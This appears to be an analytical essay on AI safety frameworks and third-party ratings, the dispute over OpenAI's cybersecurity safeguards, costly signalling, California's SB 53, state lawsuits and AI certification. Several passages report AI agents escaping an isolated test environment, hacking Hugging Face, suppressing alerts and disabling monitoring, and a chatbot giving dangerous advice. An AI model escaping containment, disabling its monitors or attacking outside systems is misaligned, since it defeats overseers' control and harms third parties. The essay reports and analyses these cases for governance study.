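A single grade can also combine opposite judgements. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B- seven months later. In between, the company had weakened its promise to pause, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed of the nine companies' frameworks, which presumably outweighed the objection. Someone who saw only the grades would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

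Letter grades can make small changes look large, too. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions because its score dropped by 0.03. (The July report gives the grade as C in its scorecard and C+ in the accompanying text.)

### Comparison with SaferAI's scores

Five of the companies in the index also appear in SaferAI's assessment of twelve safety frameworks. The index grades frameworks separately, so its ratings can be compared with SaferAI's on roughly the same question.

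| Company | SaferAI score | Index framework grade, July 2026 | Index framework grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D+ |

In July, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI held the same positions in both rankings, while Google DeepMind and Meta swapped places. The rank correlation is therefore 0.9, as with the restaurants.

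This apparently strong agreement rests on only five companies. Two random orderings of five companies would agree at least this closely about once in 24 attempts. The result also depends heavily on which edition of the index we use. In the December edition, three companies tied on C+ and two on D+, and the correlation with SaferAI's scores was only about 0.58. That edition is closer in date to SaferAI's assessment, which covers an older version of Anthropic's policy than the reviewers saw in 2026. SaferAI has since revised its ratings, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its order may have changed.

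The raters did not work independently either. The index uses SaferAI's four groups of criteria as its indicators for frameworks, and SaferAI supplied the evidence, although the institute's reviewers did all the grading. Sharing criteria should make raters agree more. A high correlation therefore shows that they can apply the same criteria in a similar way, but not that they would have chosen those criteria on their own.

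The two ratings also differ on how good the frameworks are. A B- from the index might look like a pass, but SaferAI gave the same company about a third of the marks. The two scales aren't equivalent, so the ratings don't directly contradict each other. The difference would still matter to a regulator, who usually needs to know whether a framework is good enough more than whether it is better than Meta's.

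A third set of ratings agrees less well. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do about extreme risks. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. A customer who saw only SaferAI's scores would think the two companies were about equally careful, while one who saw only AI Lab Watch's would think Google DeepMind was four times as good. Google DeepMind's 20% on both is a coincidence, since the two scales measure different things.

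### Why raters disagree

Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement more closely in finance, where agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record and investors use the ratings to choose shares. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six such agencies. The correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Ratings from the big credit agencies, which judge whether a borrower will repay, have correlations above 0.9.

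Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and traced the disagreement to three sources. *Scope* is what an agency includes. One agency may count a company's lobbying, for example, while another ignores it. *Measurement* is how an agency judges what it includes. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. *Weighting* is how much each item counts towards the total. Measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weighting 6%.

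The ratings of Meta probably differ mostly because they cover different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, and Meta's has unusually explicit scenarios for how a model could cause a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch also considers evidence such as safety research and model cards. The index is broader still and scores whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Someone who opposes the prohibition could agree with the reviewers about every fact and still reject part of the score.

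The index also gives a framework grade to four companies that have no framework. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D-, with a little credit from the reviewers for having safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. SaferAI left all four companies out.

Measurement is harder to isolate because the institute does not publish marks for individual indicators. The raters do seem to agree about some passages. Reviewers for the index complained that Google DeepMind's framework lacks clear decision-making authority, and SaferAI also scored it low for governance. Both credit Meta for its threat scenarios. This is modest evidence that experts interpret specific passages the same way, though they worked from much the same material.

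Weighting mattered little in finance, but it can change the order of AI companies with close scores, even if no reader changes their judgment of any framework. If SaferAI doubled the weight on treating risk, one of its four groups of criteria, Google DeepMind would score about 21.6% and Meta 21%. The two would change places, and SaferAI's order would match the July index exactly. If SaferAI left out governance, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by about three points.

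Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's overall view of a company seemed to affect its scores in individual categories. The same could happen in the index, since reviewers know whose documents they are grading. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, which may be because it is better in all five or because reviewers' good general impression of it raises its scores across them. Hiding the companies' names would help to distinguish these explanations for written policies, although an expert would probably still recognise most of the companies within a page.

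### A dispute over one row of OpenAI's framework

A dispute that began in February 2026 is clearer evidence than ratings of whether two people understood the same text in the same way, because both sides were interpreting one row of a table. Ratings combine too many judgements to show this.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it could not rule this out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone who read only Altman's post would think the model was High,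 which the card presents only as a possibility.

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one of the four responses listed in the row for High cybersecurity is to have safeguards against misalignment in place for large-scale internal deployment. These are meant to stop a model that staff use widely from deceiving them or getting round the controls on it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of going ahead without these safeguards. If the accusation is true, the company might have broken California's SB 53 as well as its own policy.

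OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. It had written in the system card that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High hacking ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

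Both interpretations have some support in the table. One column describes the risk, and there OpenAI warns that a model able to get past the company's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column lists the safeguards and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI carries the condition over from one column to the other, while its critics take the list as it stands. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". (Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of the seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index.)

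Both sides know what each phrase means, but they disagree about whether a condition in one cell limits an instruction in the next. The framework has no rule for this.

I think the wording supports the critics' reading better than OpenAI's. A separate table in the framework already lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and a High capability of any kind. On OpenAI's interpretation, the line about misalignment in the cybersecurity row would add little to that. But autonomy is part of the only explanation the row gives for worrying about misalignment, so OpenAI may well have intended the interpretation it now gives.

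Stein-Perlman had noticed the problem ten months earlier, before there was a particular model to defend or attack. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published soon after the framework, Stein-Perlman listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of a High cybersecurity rating, and added in a footnote that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". This is good evidence that the ambiguity was real, because Stein-Perlman is an expert reader and a frequent critic of OpenAI who could easily have chosen the stricter interpretation. It also shows that a careful outsider could find the problem long before OpenAI says it did.

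Even if the two sides accepted OpenAI's reading of the wording, they would still have to agree on whether the model had long-range autonomy. Nolan quotes a spokesperson who said that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked it, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped a benchmark of autonomous work.

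The system card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI concedes that it has no robust tests of long-range autonomy. It says the model's performance in simulated attacks on computer networks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company.

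OpenAI also handled uncertainty about hacking and autonomy differently. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. A reader who learned the company's precautionary rule from the first case would have guessed wrong about the second.

No authority appears to have published a ruling on the complaint. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's models had misbehaved, some experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

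A regulator taking up the case would first have to check whether SB 53 applies to this framework or only to OpenAI's separate compliance framework, and then decide how much weight to give a company's later explanation of its own text. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company can settle an ambiguity on the day it releases a model by announcing what it meant, regulators will rarely find a violation. But if regulators punish ambiguous promises severely, companies may replace them with promises too vague to break. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had named a specific safeguard and its trigger.

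### What users make of labels

Users who heard about this argument probably did so from the news. During the day on 10 February, Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher in its story and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the accusation. People who read only the headline may have come away with different impressions depending on when they saw it.

Experiments on ordinary users have mostly tested short labels rather than long documents. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Survey participants trusted an AI system more, and were more willing to use it, when it had a certification label, and the effect was larger for high-stakes uses. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but helped less with worries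 about the system's performance.

*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, reports an online experiment with about 450 people in which seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these seals least.

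The two studies used different labels and samples, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither result shows that people interpreted a label correctly, because a label can increase trust among people who misunderstand it. Someone who took a data-protection seal as proof that a chatbot gives accurate medical advice would trust it more, and a researcher who measured only trust would count the seal as a success.

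Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested meaning more directly in *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* (2023). They surveyed about 5,000 people in five countries on which kinds of online content various labels should apply to. People tended to apply "AI generated" to content that AI had made, even if it wasn't misleading, and "manipulated" to misleading content, even if AI hadn't made it. Ordinary readers can therefore agree fairly precisely on what labels mean, at least when the words are common and the examples are easy to picture, though terms such as "High" or "ASL-3" meet neither condition.

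No published study appears to have tested how regulators or ordinary users interpret frontier safety frameworks, system cards or risk reports. The ratings come from specialists, and the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex involved a company and its existing critics. We can't infer from either whether officials in Sacramento and Brussels would interpret the same paragraph the same way.

A basic study would not be hard to run. Researchers could take a dozen passages from published frameworks, remove the company names, and pair each with a short description of an imaginary model and its test results. They would then separately ask regulators, raters and business customers whether the company must add safeguards, may add them, or doesn't need to do anything. The row on High cybersecurity would be a good first passage because people who know the subject well have already given two different answers about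 it.

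## What makes a safety signal costly to fake

Even if regulators, raters and customers all understood a safety framework in the same way, they would still have to decide whether to believe it. A developer can publish a false claim about its testing to increase sales, using the same words as a developer whose claim is true. Readers can tell the two apart only if the claim is a *costly signal*, meaning that it is harder or more expensive to send for developers that lack the quality it reports than for those that have it.

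### Spence's model in numbers

Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, nearly all of whom claim to be good workers. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays before finding out what the applicant can do. He argued that a degree can help the employer choose even if the courses have nothing to do with the job, provided that able people find it easier to get one. Getting a degree takes time and effort as well as money.

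Suppose an AI developer gains $4 million if readers think it is careful instead of careless. It will send a signal if the signal costs less than that.

| Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | −2 | Only the careful one |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 | Neither |
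| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Both |

A signal separates the careful developer from the careless one only if the value of being believed lies between their costs of sending it. Only the signal that costs the careful developer 2 and the careless one 6 meets this condition. When the signal costs each of them 5, neither sends it. When it costs them 0.5 and 1.5, the careless developer's cost is three times as high, but it still gains from sending the signal, so both do.

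Once both careful and careless developers send a signal, readers learn to ignore it, and it is no longer worth 4. If half of all developers are careful, a developer that looks average might gain 2. Both kinds would still send the signal, which costs 0.1, because a developer without it would look careless. Spence found that employers can similarly require a qualification for years while learning nothing from it about the people who have it.

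A signal can also stop working as an industry grows. If being believed became worth 20, careless developers would spend 6 on a signal that used to deter them.

A costlier signal isn't necessarily more informative. In Spence's example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and a unit of education costs able workers half as much as it costs the others. An employer who requires 1.1 units can tell the two groups apart perfectly. Requiring 1.9 units costs able workers more without sorting the groups any better. Similarly, if careless developers already wouldn't write a 200-page system card, a 400-page one would mostly take up more of careful developers' time.

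The available signals may also all be too easy or too demanding. Spence imagined that people could get only one or three units of education. One unit is too little to deter less able workers, and three are too much to be worthwhile even for able ones. AI developers would be in this position if they could choose only between signing a pledge and shutting down their research for a year.

In Spence's model, employers eventually see how well their recruits work and can correct a mistaken belief about what a degree shows. Readers of safety documents rarely get such feedback, because a careless developer may go years without a serious accident. Readers can therefore keep trusting a worthless signal for longer than employers would trust a worthless degree.

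### Cheap talk and evidence that nobody would stage

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. People can learn from cheap talk when the speaker has no reason to lie, as when a driver tells a passenger which way the car will turn. But careless developers do have a reason to lie, because they too want readers to think they are careful. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, a company spokesperson replied, "We take misalignment seriously" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may well be true, but a company that didn't take misalignment seriously would probably have said it too.

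A claim that takes little effort to write can still be a costly signal if lying is risky. Suppose a claim about testing costs 0.1 to write, a false claim has a 30% chance of exposure, and exposure costs the developer 20. A liar's average cost would be 0.1 plus 30% of 20, or 6.1, which is more than the claim is worth, while an honest developer's cost would be only 0.1. Even if investigators wrongly exposed one honest developer in twenty as a liar, the average cost of honesty would rise only to 1.1.

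Some evidence is hard to fake however much a company spends. Spence took the term *indices* from the political scientist Robert Jervis and used it for attributes that people can't change, reserving "signals" for those they can. A person's past record is an index because nobody can alter it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No company would fake an incident like this to improve its image, so outsiders can take it as real evidence about OpenAI's controls.

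A clean record is harder to interpret, because the company may have been lucky or may not have looked for problems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is alarming, but a company that watched its agents less closely might have counted fewer cases. Readers who punish developers for high counts may therefore reward those with the worst monitoring.

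### The main signals, from cheapest to most expensive to copy

Developers don't publish how much money or effort their safety documents take, so ranking signals by how hard they are to fake requires some judgement. The best guide is the easiest way a careless developer could copy each signal, since it has no reason to choose a harder one.

| Signal, cheapest first | Cheapest way to copy it | What the copier risks |
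|---|---|---|
| Signed pledge | Sign the same text as everyone else | Embarrassment if it later does nothing |
| Framework with mostly discretionary wording | Adapt a competitor's framework | Very little, because the promises are hard to break |
| Certificate for management processes | Pay for an assessment and write the procedures it requires | Losing the certificate |
| System card or risk report based on the company's own tests | Run easy tests and report them accurately | Criticism from experts |
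| Framework with firm conditions for release | Publish it and hope no model meets the conditions | Delaying a valuable model or visibly breaking a promise |
| Results from outside testers who are free to publish | Hope that the testers miss the problem | Bad results that the company cannot edit |

Signing a pledge takes little work beyond legal review. Writing a framework takes more, and judging by METR's list, several Seoul signatories never wrote one. A framework is still easy to copy if it mainly lists things the company "may consider". A certificate is harder to fake because someone else has to approve the company's procedures, although a lenient certifier would make it easier.

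A system card is harder to fake if readers expect particular tests. A careless developer could run those tests properly, but it would then be doing part of a careful developer's work rather than faking it. It could invent the results, but the staff who run its tests would know. The simplest way to fake the card is to choose an easy test and report the score truthfully, because a regulator would then have trouble finding a false statement in it.

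Firm conditions for release are an unusual signal because they demand almost nothing of a company on the day it publishes them. They become a burden later, if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready and the company has to delay its release. A careless developer can put off that burden by weakening the framework first, so readers should give a firm promise more credit if the company has already held back a model to keep it.

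The ranking covers only what a careless developer would pay. In Spence's model, the careful developer's cost matters just as much, which makes some impressive gestures less informative. A six-month pause on all new models might cost both kinds of developer the same in lost sales, in which case readers could not tell which kind had paused. A promise to withhold a model until it has particular safeguards is a better signal. It costs little for a careful developer, which would have built those safeguards anyway, but a careless one would have to build them from scratch or keep the model off the market. Of the documents that developers write themselves, those containing this kind of promise come closest to the signal that costs a careful developer 2 and a careless one 6.

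### What a $1 million fine can deter

California's SB 53 makes some false signals financially costly. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a fine if it breaks its own safety framework, fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or makes certain false statements. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

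Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and launching early. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine of $1 million, it would still be $49 million better off. If the attorney general discovered only one such breach in ten, the fine would cost the company $100,000 on average. The smallest company that the law treats as large has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue.

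Lawmakers cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A $10 million penalty would have been about a week's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. It would have deterred more breaches, but not a breach worth $50 million to the developer.

The maximum penalty depends on how a court would count violations, and the statute has no rule for counting them. If a developer skipped one test on one model, a court might count a single violation, or one for every day the model stayed on sale. Under the daily count, a hundred days would bring the maximum to $100 million. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI also note that it is legally unclear what breaking a framework means.

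A developer can also reduce its risk of being fined by promising less, since SB 53 lets it decide how strict its framework will be. It can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine therefore makes it somewhat more expensive to break a firm promise, but it doesn't make vague promises more informative.

### False statements and whistleblowers

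SB 53's rule on false statements may do more than its fines to separate honest developers from dishonest ones. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

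This exemption has a justification in Spence's model. If the law punished every error, careful developers would face almost the same legal risk as liars and might publish less. The exemption lowers that risk for honest developers. It also requires the statement to be reasonable, so a company that never checked its claim should find it hard to use. How well this works in practice depends largely on whether the attorney general can find out what the company knew when it made the statement.

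Employees are the people most likely to know when a safety signal is faked. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. If one of them shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on the company's response.

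These protections make lying more expensive by raising the chance of exposure. In the example of the skipped test, raising that chance from one in ten to one in two would raise the expected fine from $100,000 to $500,000. That is still small next to $50 million, so whistleblowers will deter lies mainly when exposure also harms the company in ways other than the fine.

### Reputation

Spence deliberately left reputation out of the model. Most people look for a job too rarely to build a reputation for honest applications, so the cost of the signal has to deter dishonest ones instead. AI developers, by contrast, are few and known to everyone in the industry, and they publish safety claims several times a year.

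Suppose a developer expects ten more releases, and being believed is worth 4 each time. If one exposed lie would end that trust, the developer has 40 to lose, so a 10% chance of exposure would cancel the gain of 4 from lying. Reputation could therefore make even a document that is easy to write informative.

Customers would have to care, though, and have a better developer to switch to. Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesperson described the problem behind the Hugging Face attack as one that "every major AI lab" has identified. If customers accept this, they have less reason to leave OpenAI. A company that plans to sell itself, or that believes the next two years will decide which developers survive, also has less reason to protect its reputation for later releases.

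### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

The 2026 state suits rely on OpenAI's public claims about safety, but they mostly concern whether its products and testing were safe, not the wording of its safety framework.

In a complaint filed on 16 November, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and it broke its own internal policies. No court has yet tested these allegations.

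The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The choice matters because the state is asking for more than fines. Boone reports that it wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the practices in question. Giving up profits would deter large breaches much better than a fixed fine. If the developer that gained $50 million by skipping a test were certain to be caught, and had to return all of it and pay a $1 million fine, it would end up $1 million worse off than if it had kept its promise. But with only a 50% chance of being caught, it would still gain $24.5 million on average by skipping the test.

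Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The state's Attorney General accuses them of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI promoted the chatbot as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings. The dispute is therefore about what the company told ordinary users, few of whom will have read a safety framework.

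PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the suit's legal grounds. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the return of profits. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. The suit also names Altman personally, and an executive may worry more about a personal judgment than about one the company can pay.

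At least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did. Boone says their cases are about harm to children, dangerous medical advice and conversations that encouraged paranoia or violence. Like Florida's, these suits could make a company more careful about calling a chatbot safe, but they are less likely to affect what it writes about biological weapons.

Lawsuits can also make it riskier for companies to be honest about danger. In a separate case, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, drawing much of their case from the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the harm from a catastrophic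 accident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The nonprofits say the companies have been "frank" about these dangers and are carrying on regardless.

California's complaint similarly cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A lawyer who reads both complaints might advise a developer to publish less. But California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages, so withholding information has legal risks too. To encourage honest signals, courts would need to punish concealment more heavily than disclosure, even when the disclosed facts are worse.

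### Decoupling: why companies adopt rules they may not follow

A company can publish a safety framework it doesn't follow without deciding to deceive anyone. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt policies, departments and job titles because other people expect a proper organisation to have them. They called these expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whether or not they improve the work. An organisation that meets them gains legitimacy, which helps it attract money and survive.

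One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a building's owner needs to avoid accusations of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. A company may also hire economists to produce forecasts that nobody reads, because investors trust a plan more if it comes with a forecast. If the plan fails, the managers can show that they took the proper steps.

Rules that satisfy outsiders may not suit the work, because they tend to be general while the work changes from day to day. Different outsiders may also want incompatible things. An organisation that checked its work closely against all its rules would produce a public record of its failures. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations avoid this by decoupling, which lets staff do whatever seems practical while the formal rules stay in place. Managers keep goals vague, inspect as little as possible and assume everyone is acting in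 good faith. Outsiders often go along with this because inspection is difficult and awkward for them too.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge the results. Buyers can inspect a car, so a car maker has to make cars that work. It is harder to tell whether a school has educated its pupils, so people look at its certificates and timetables instead. AI safety is more like education, because a year without a catastrophe shows very little about how well a company guards against one.

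Spence showed that an uninformative requirement can survive because anyone who ignores it looks bad. Meyer and Rowan reach a similar conclusion by a different route, and add that organisations under the same expectations will look alike on paper even if they work very differently. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, describes how these expectations become more firmly established as more organisations conform. By this account, the similar outlines of twelve safety frameworks could mean that companies know what a framework ought to look like, and are not evidence of similar practice.

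### The reply: public promises can bind

Even an insincere promise can change what a company does, because other people can use it. Staff can cite it in an argument over a release date. Under SB 53, breaking the published framework is also against the law, so safety staff who report a breach have legal protection. A private memo would not give them the same grounds to complain.

Critics can also use the promise against the company. Without OpenAI's assurances about monitoring, California might still have a nuisance case over the Hugging Face attack, but it would have little basis for claiming that the company misled anyone. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them.

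Meyer and Rowan anticipated part of this reply. They thought people who publicly support an organisation's rules also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and that their confidence is "in no way fraudulent". A safety team set up for show might still hire people who believe in the job and do it well. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are worse for society overall. Their article is a theory with examples, so it can't show how often promises constrain what organisations do.

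SaferAI's assessment provides some evidence of decoupling. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described anything like a dedicated risk executive. Meyer and Rowan would expect this from organisations that prefer not to inspect themselves, although a company could have auditors without mentioning them in its framework.

California alleges that OpenAI claimed strict oversight in public but practiced weak oversight in the laboratory. If the state proves this, it would be stronger evidence. But the complaint's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two failures. If OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs and carried on, the company's assurances no longer reflected how it worked. If they missed the signs, OpenAI may have sincerely tried to monitor its agents and done it badly. Outsiders would need internal messages and logs to find out which happened.

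OpenAI kept some research jobs paused in August 2026 after it applied its precautionary Critical label to Astra. This is the best recent evidence for the reply, because a purely ceremonial framework would not have stopped any research. But the pause came only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have acted more from fear of another incident than from respect for its own rules.

In a smaller example, Google and xAI both began publishing their model cards on time before SB 53 took effect. They may have been preparing for the law, but they could not yet be fined. Publishing a card on time also takes little effort and is easy to check, so it is a mild test of whether a company will keep a promise.

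Promises to publish something are easier to enforce than promises about what happens inside a lab, because anyone can see on launch day that a card is missing. By contrast, OpenAI says it did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, so neither OpenAI's critics nor its staff could have used its promises to stop the attack while it was happening.

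## Certificates, badges and signed pledges

A developer can also have a third party vouch for it, or sign a pledge that other companies have signed. Readers who see a logo or a name on a list may feel that they no longer need to read the documents behind it. A logo is only about as reliable as the check that preceded it, and companies usually sign pledges without being checked.

### How a company gets a certificate

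Certification starts with a standard, a published list of requirements. The company chooses a *scope*, meaning the part of its business it wants certified, and hires a certifier. The certifier reads the company's procedures, then interviews staff and samples records to find out whether people follow them. If the certifier is satisfied, it issues a certificate. Certificates for management standards normally last three years, with a shorter check each year. An accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.

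Readers can easily overlook a certificate's scope. A bakery chain could certify how its head office orders flour, then hang the certificate in forty shops whose kitchens nobody has inspected.

AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* describes ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, as the AI counterpart of older standards for quality and information security. An organisation that adopts it must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to handle them, audit its own work and correct any faults. But the organisation decides for itself which risks are acceptable, so a company with a high tolerance for danger could in principle meet the standard, as long as it wrote that tolerance down and followed its own procedures.

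Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman Compliance issued the certificate, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, accredited Schellman. Readers can therefore infer that an accredited outsider examined how Anthropic manages its AI work and found that it met the standard. This is useful because the standard requires internal audits, which many published safety frameworks leave out.

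The announcement also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements of Anthropic's system. Certifiers of management systems check that a company has a testing process and uses it, but they don't normally repeat the tests, so the phrase doesn't imply that Schellman tested Claude. A company can also raise its own estimate of the danger from its models, as Anthropic did in August 2026, without breaching the standard.

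Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) states the certificate's scope, so the same reader might assume that it covers everything Anthropic does. Anthropic refers readers to its online Trust Center for the certificate. By contrast, the software company ServiceNow says in a footnote to its announcement that its certificate covers only the management system supporting its ServiceNow AI products. For a frontier developer, it matters most whether the scope includes research and the models that only its staff use, or just the products it sells.

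Anthropic's certificate also came before ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers that appeared later in 2025. The AI Governance Handbook describes certification under ISO/IEC 42001 as credible only from the second half of that year. It lists IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport as later recipients. An airport and a company that trains frontier models can hold the same certificate, though they manage very different dangers.

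### Why untrustworthy websites bought a trust seal

Nobody seems to have tested whether holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates behave better than other companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) ran a similar test on an older badge, the TRUSTe privacy seal. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, which they often displayed where visitors had to enter personal details.

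Edelman took about half a million of the web's most popular sites and noted which were on TRUSTe's member list. He then looked up each site's results in tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave every sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman ran the same comparison for a competing seal, BBBOnLine Privacy.

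| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine Privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine Privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 38 per 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 per 10,000 trustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. It also held, with weaker statistical support, among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests.

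TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme, and that a third was on its list because of a database error. The corrections make little difference. Even without all four sites, the untrustworthy share would be about 5%, and any harshness in SiteAdvisor's tests would also have affected the sites without a seal. (Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

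The objection about privacy is stronger, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send. When a tester gave an address to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, 485 messages a week arrived from many different senders. Such a site might have followed every rule it had agreed to, but visitors who saw the word "trust" beside a sign-up form probably expected better.

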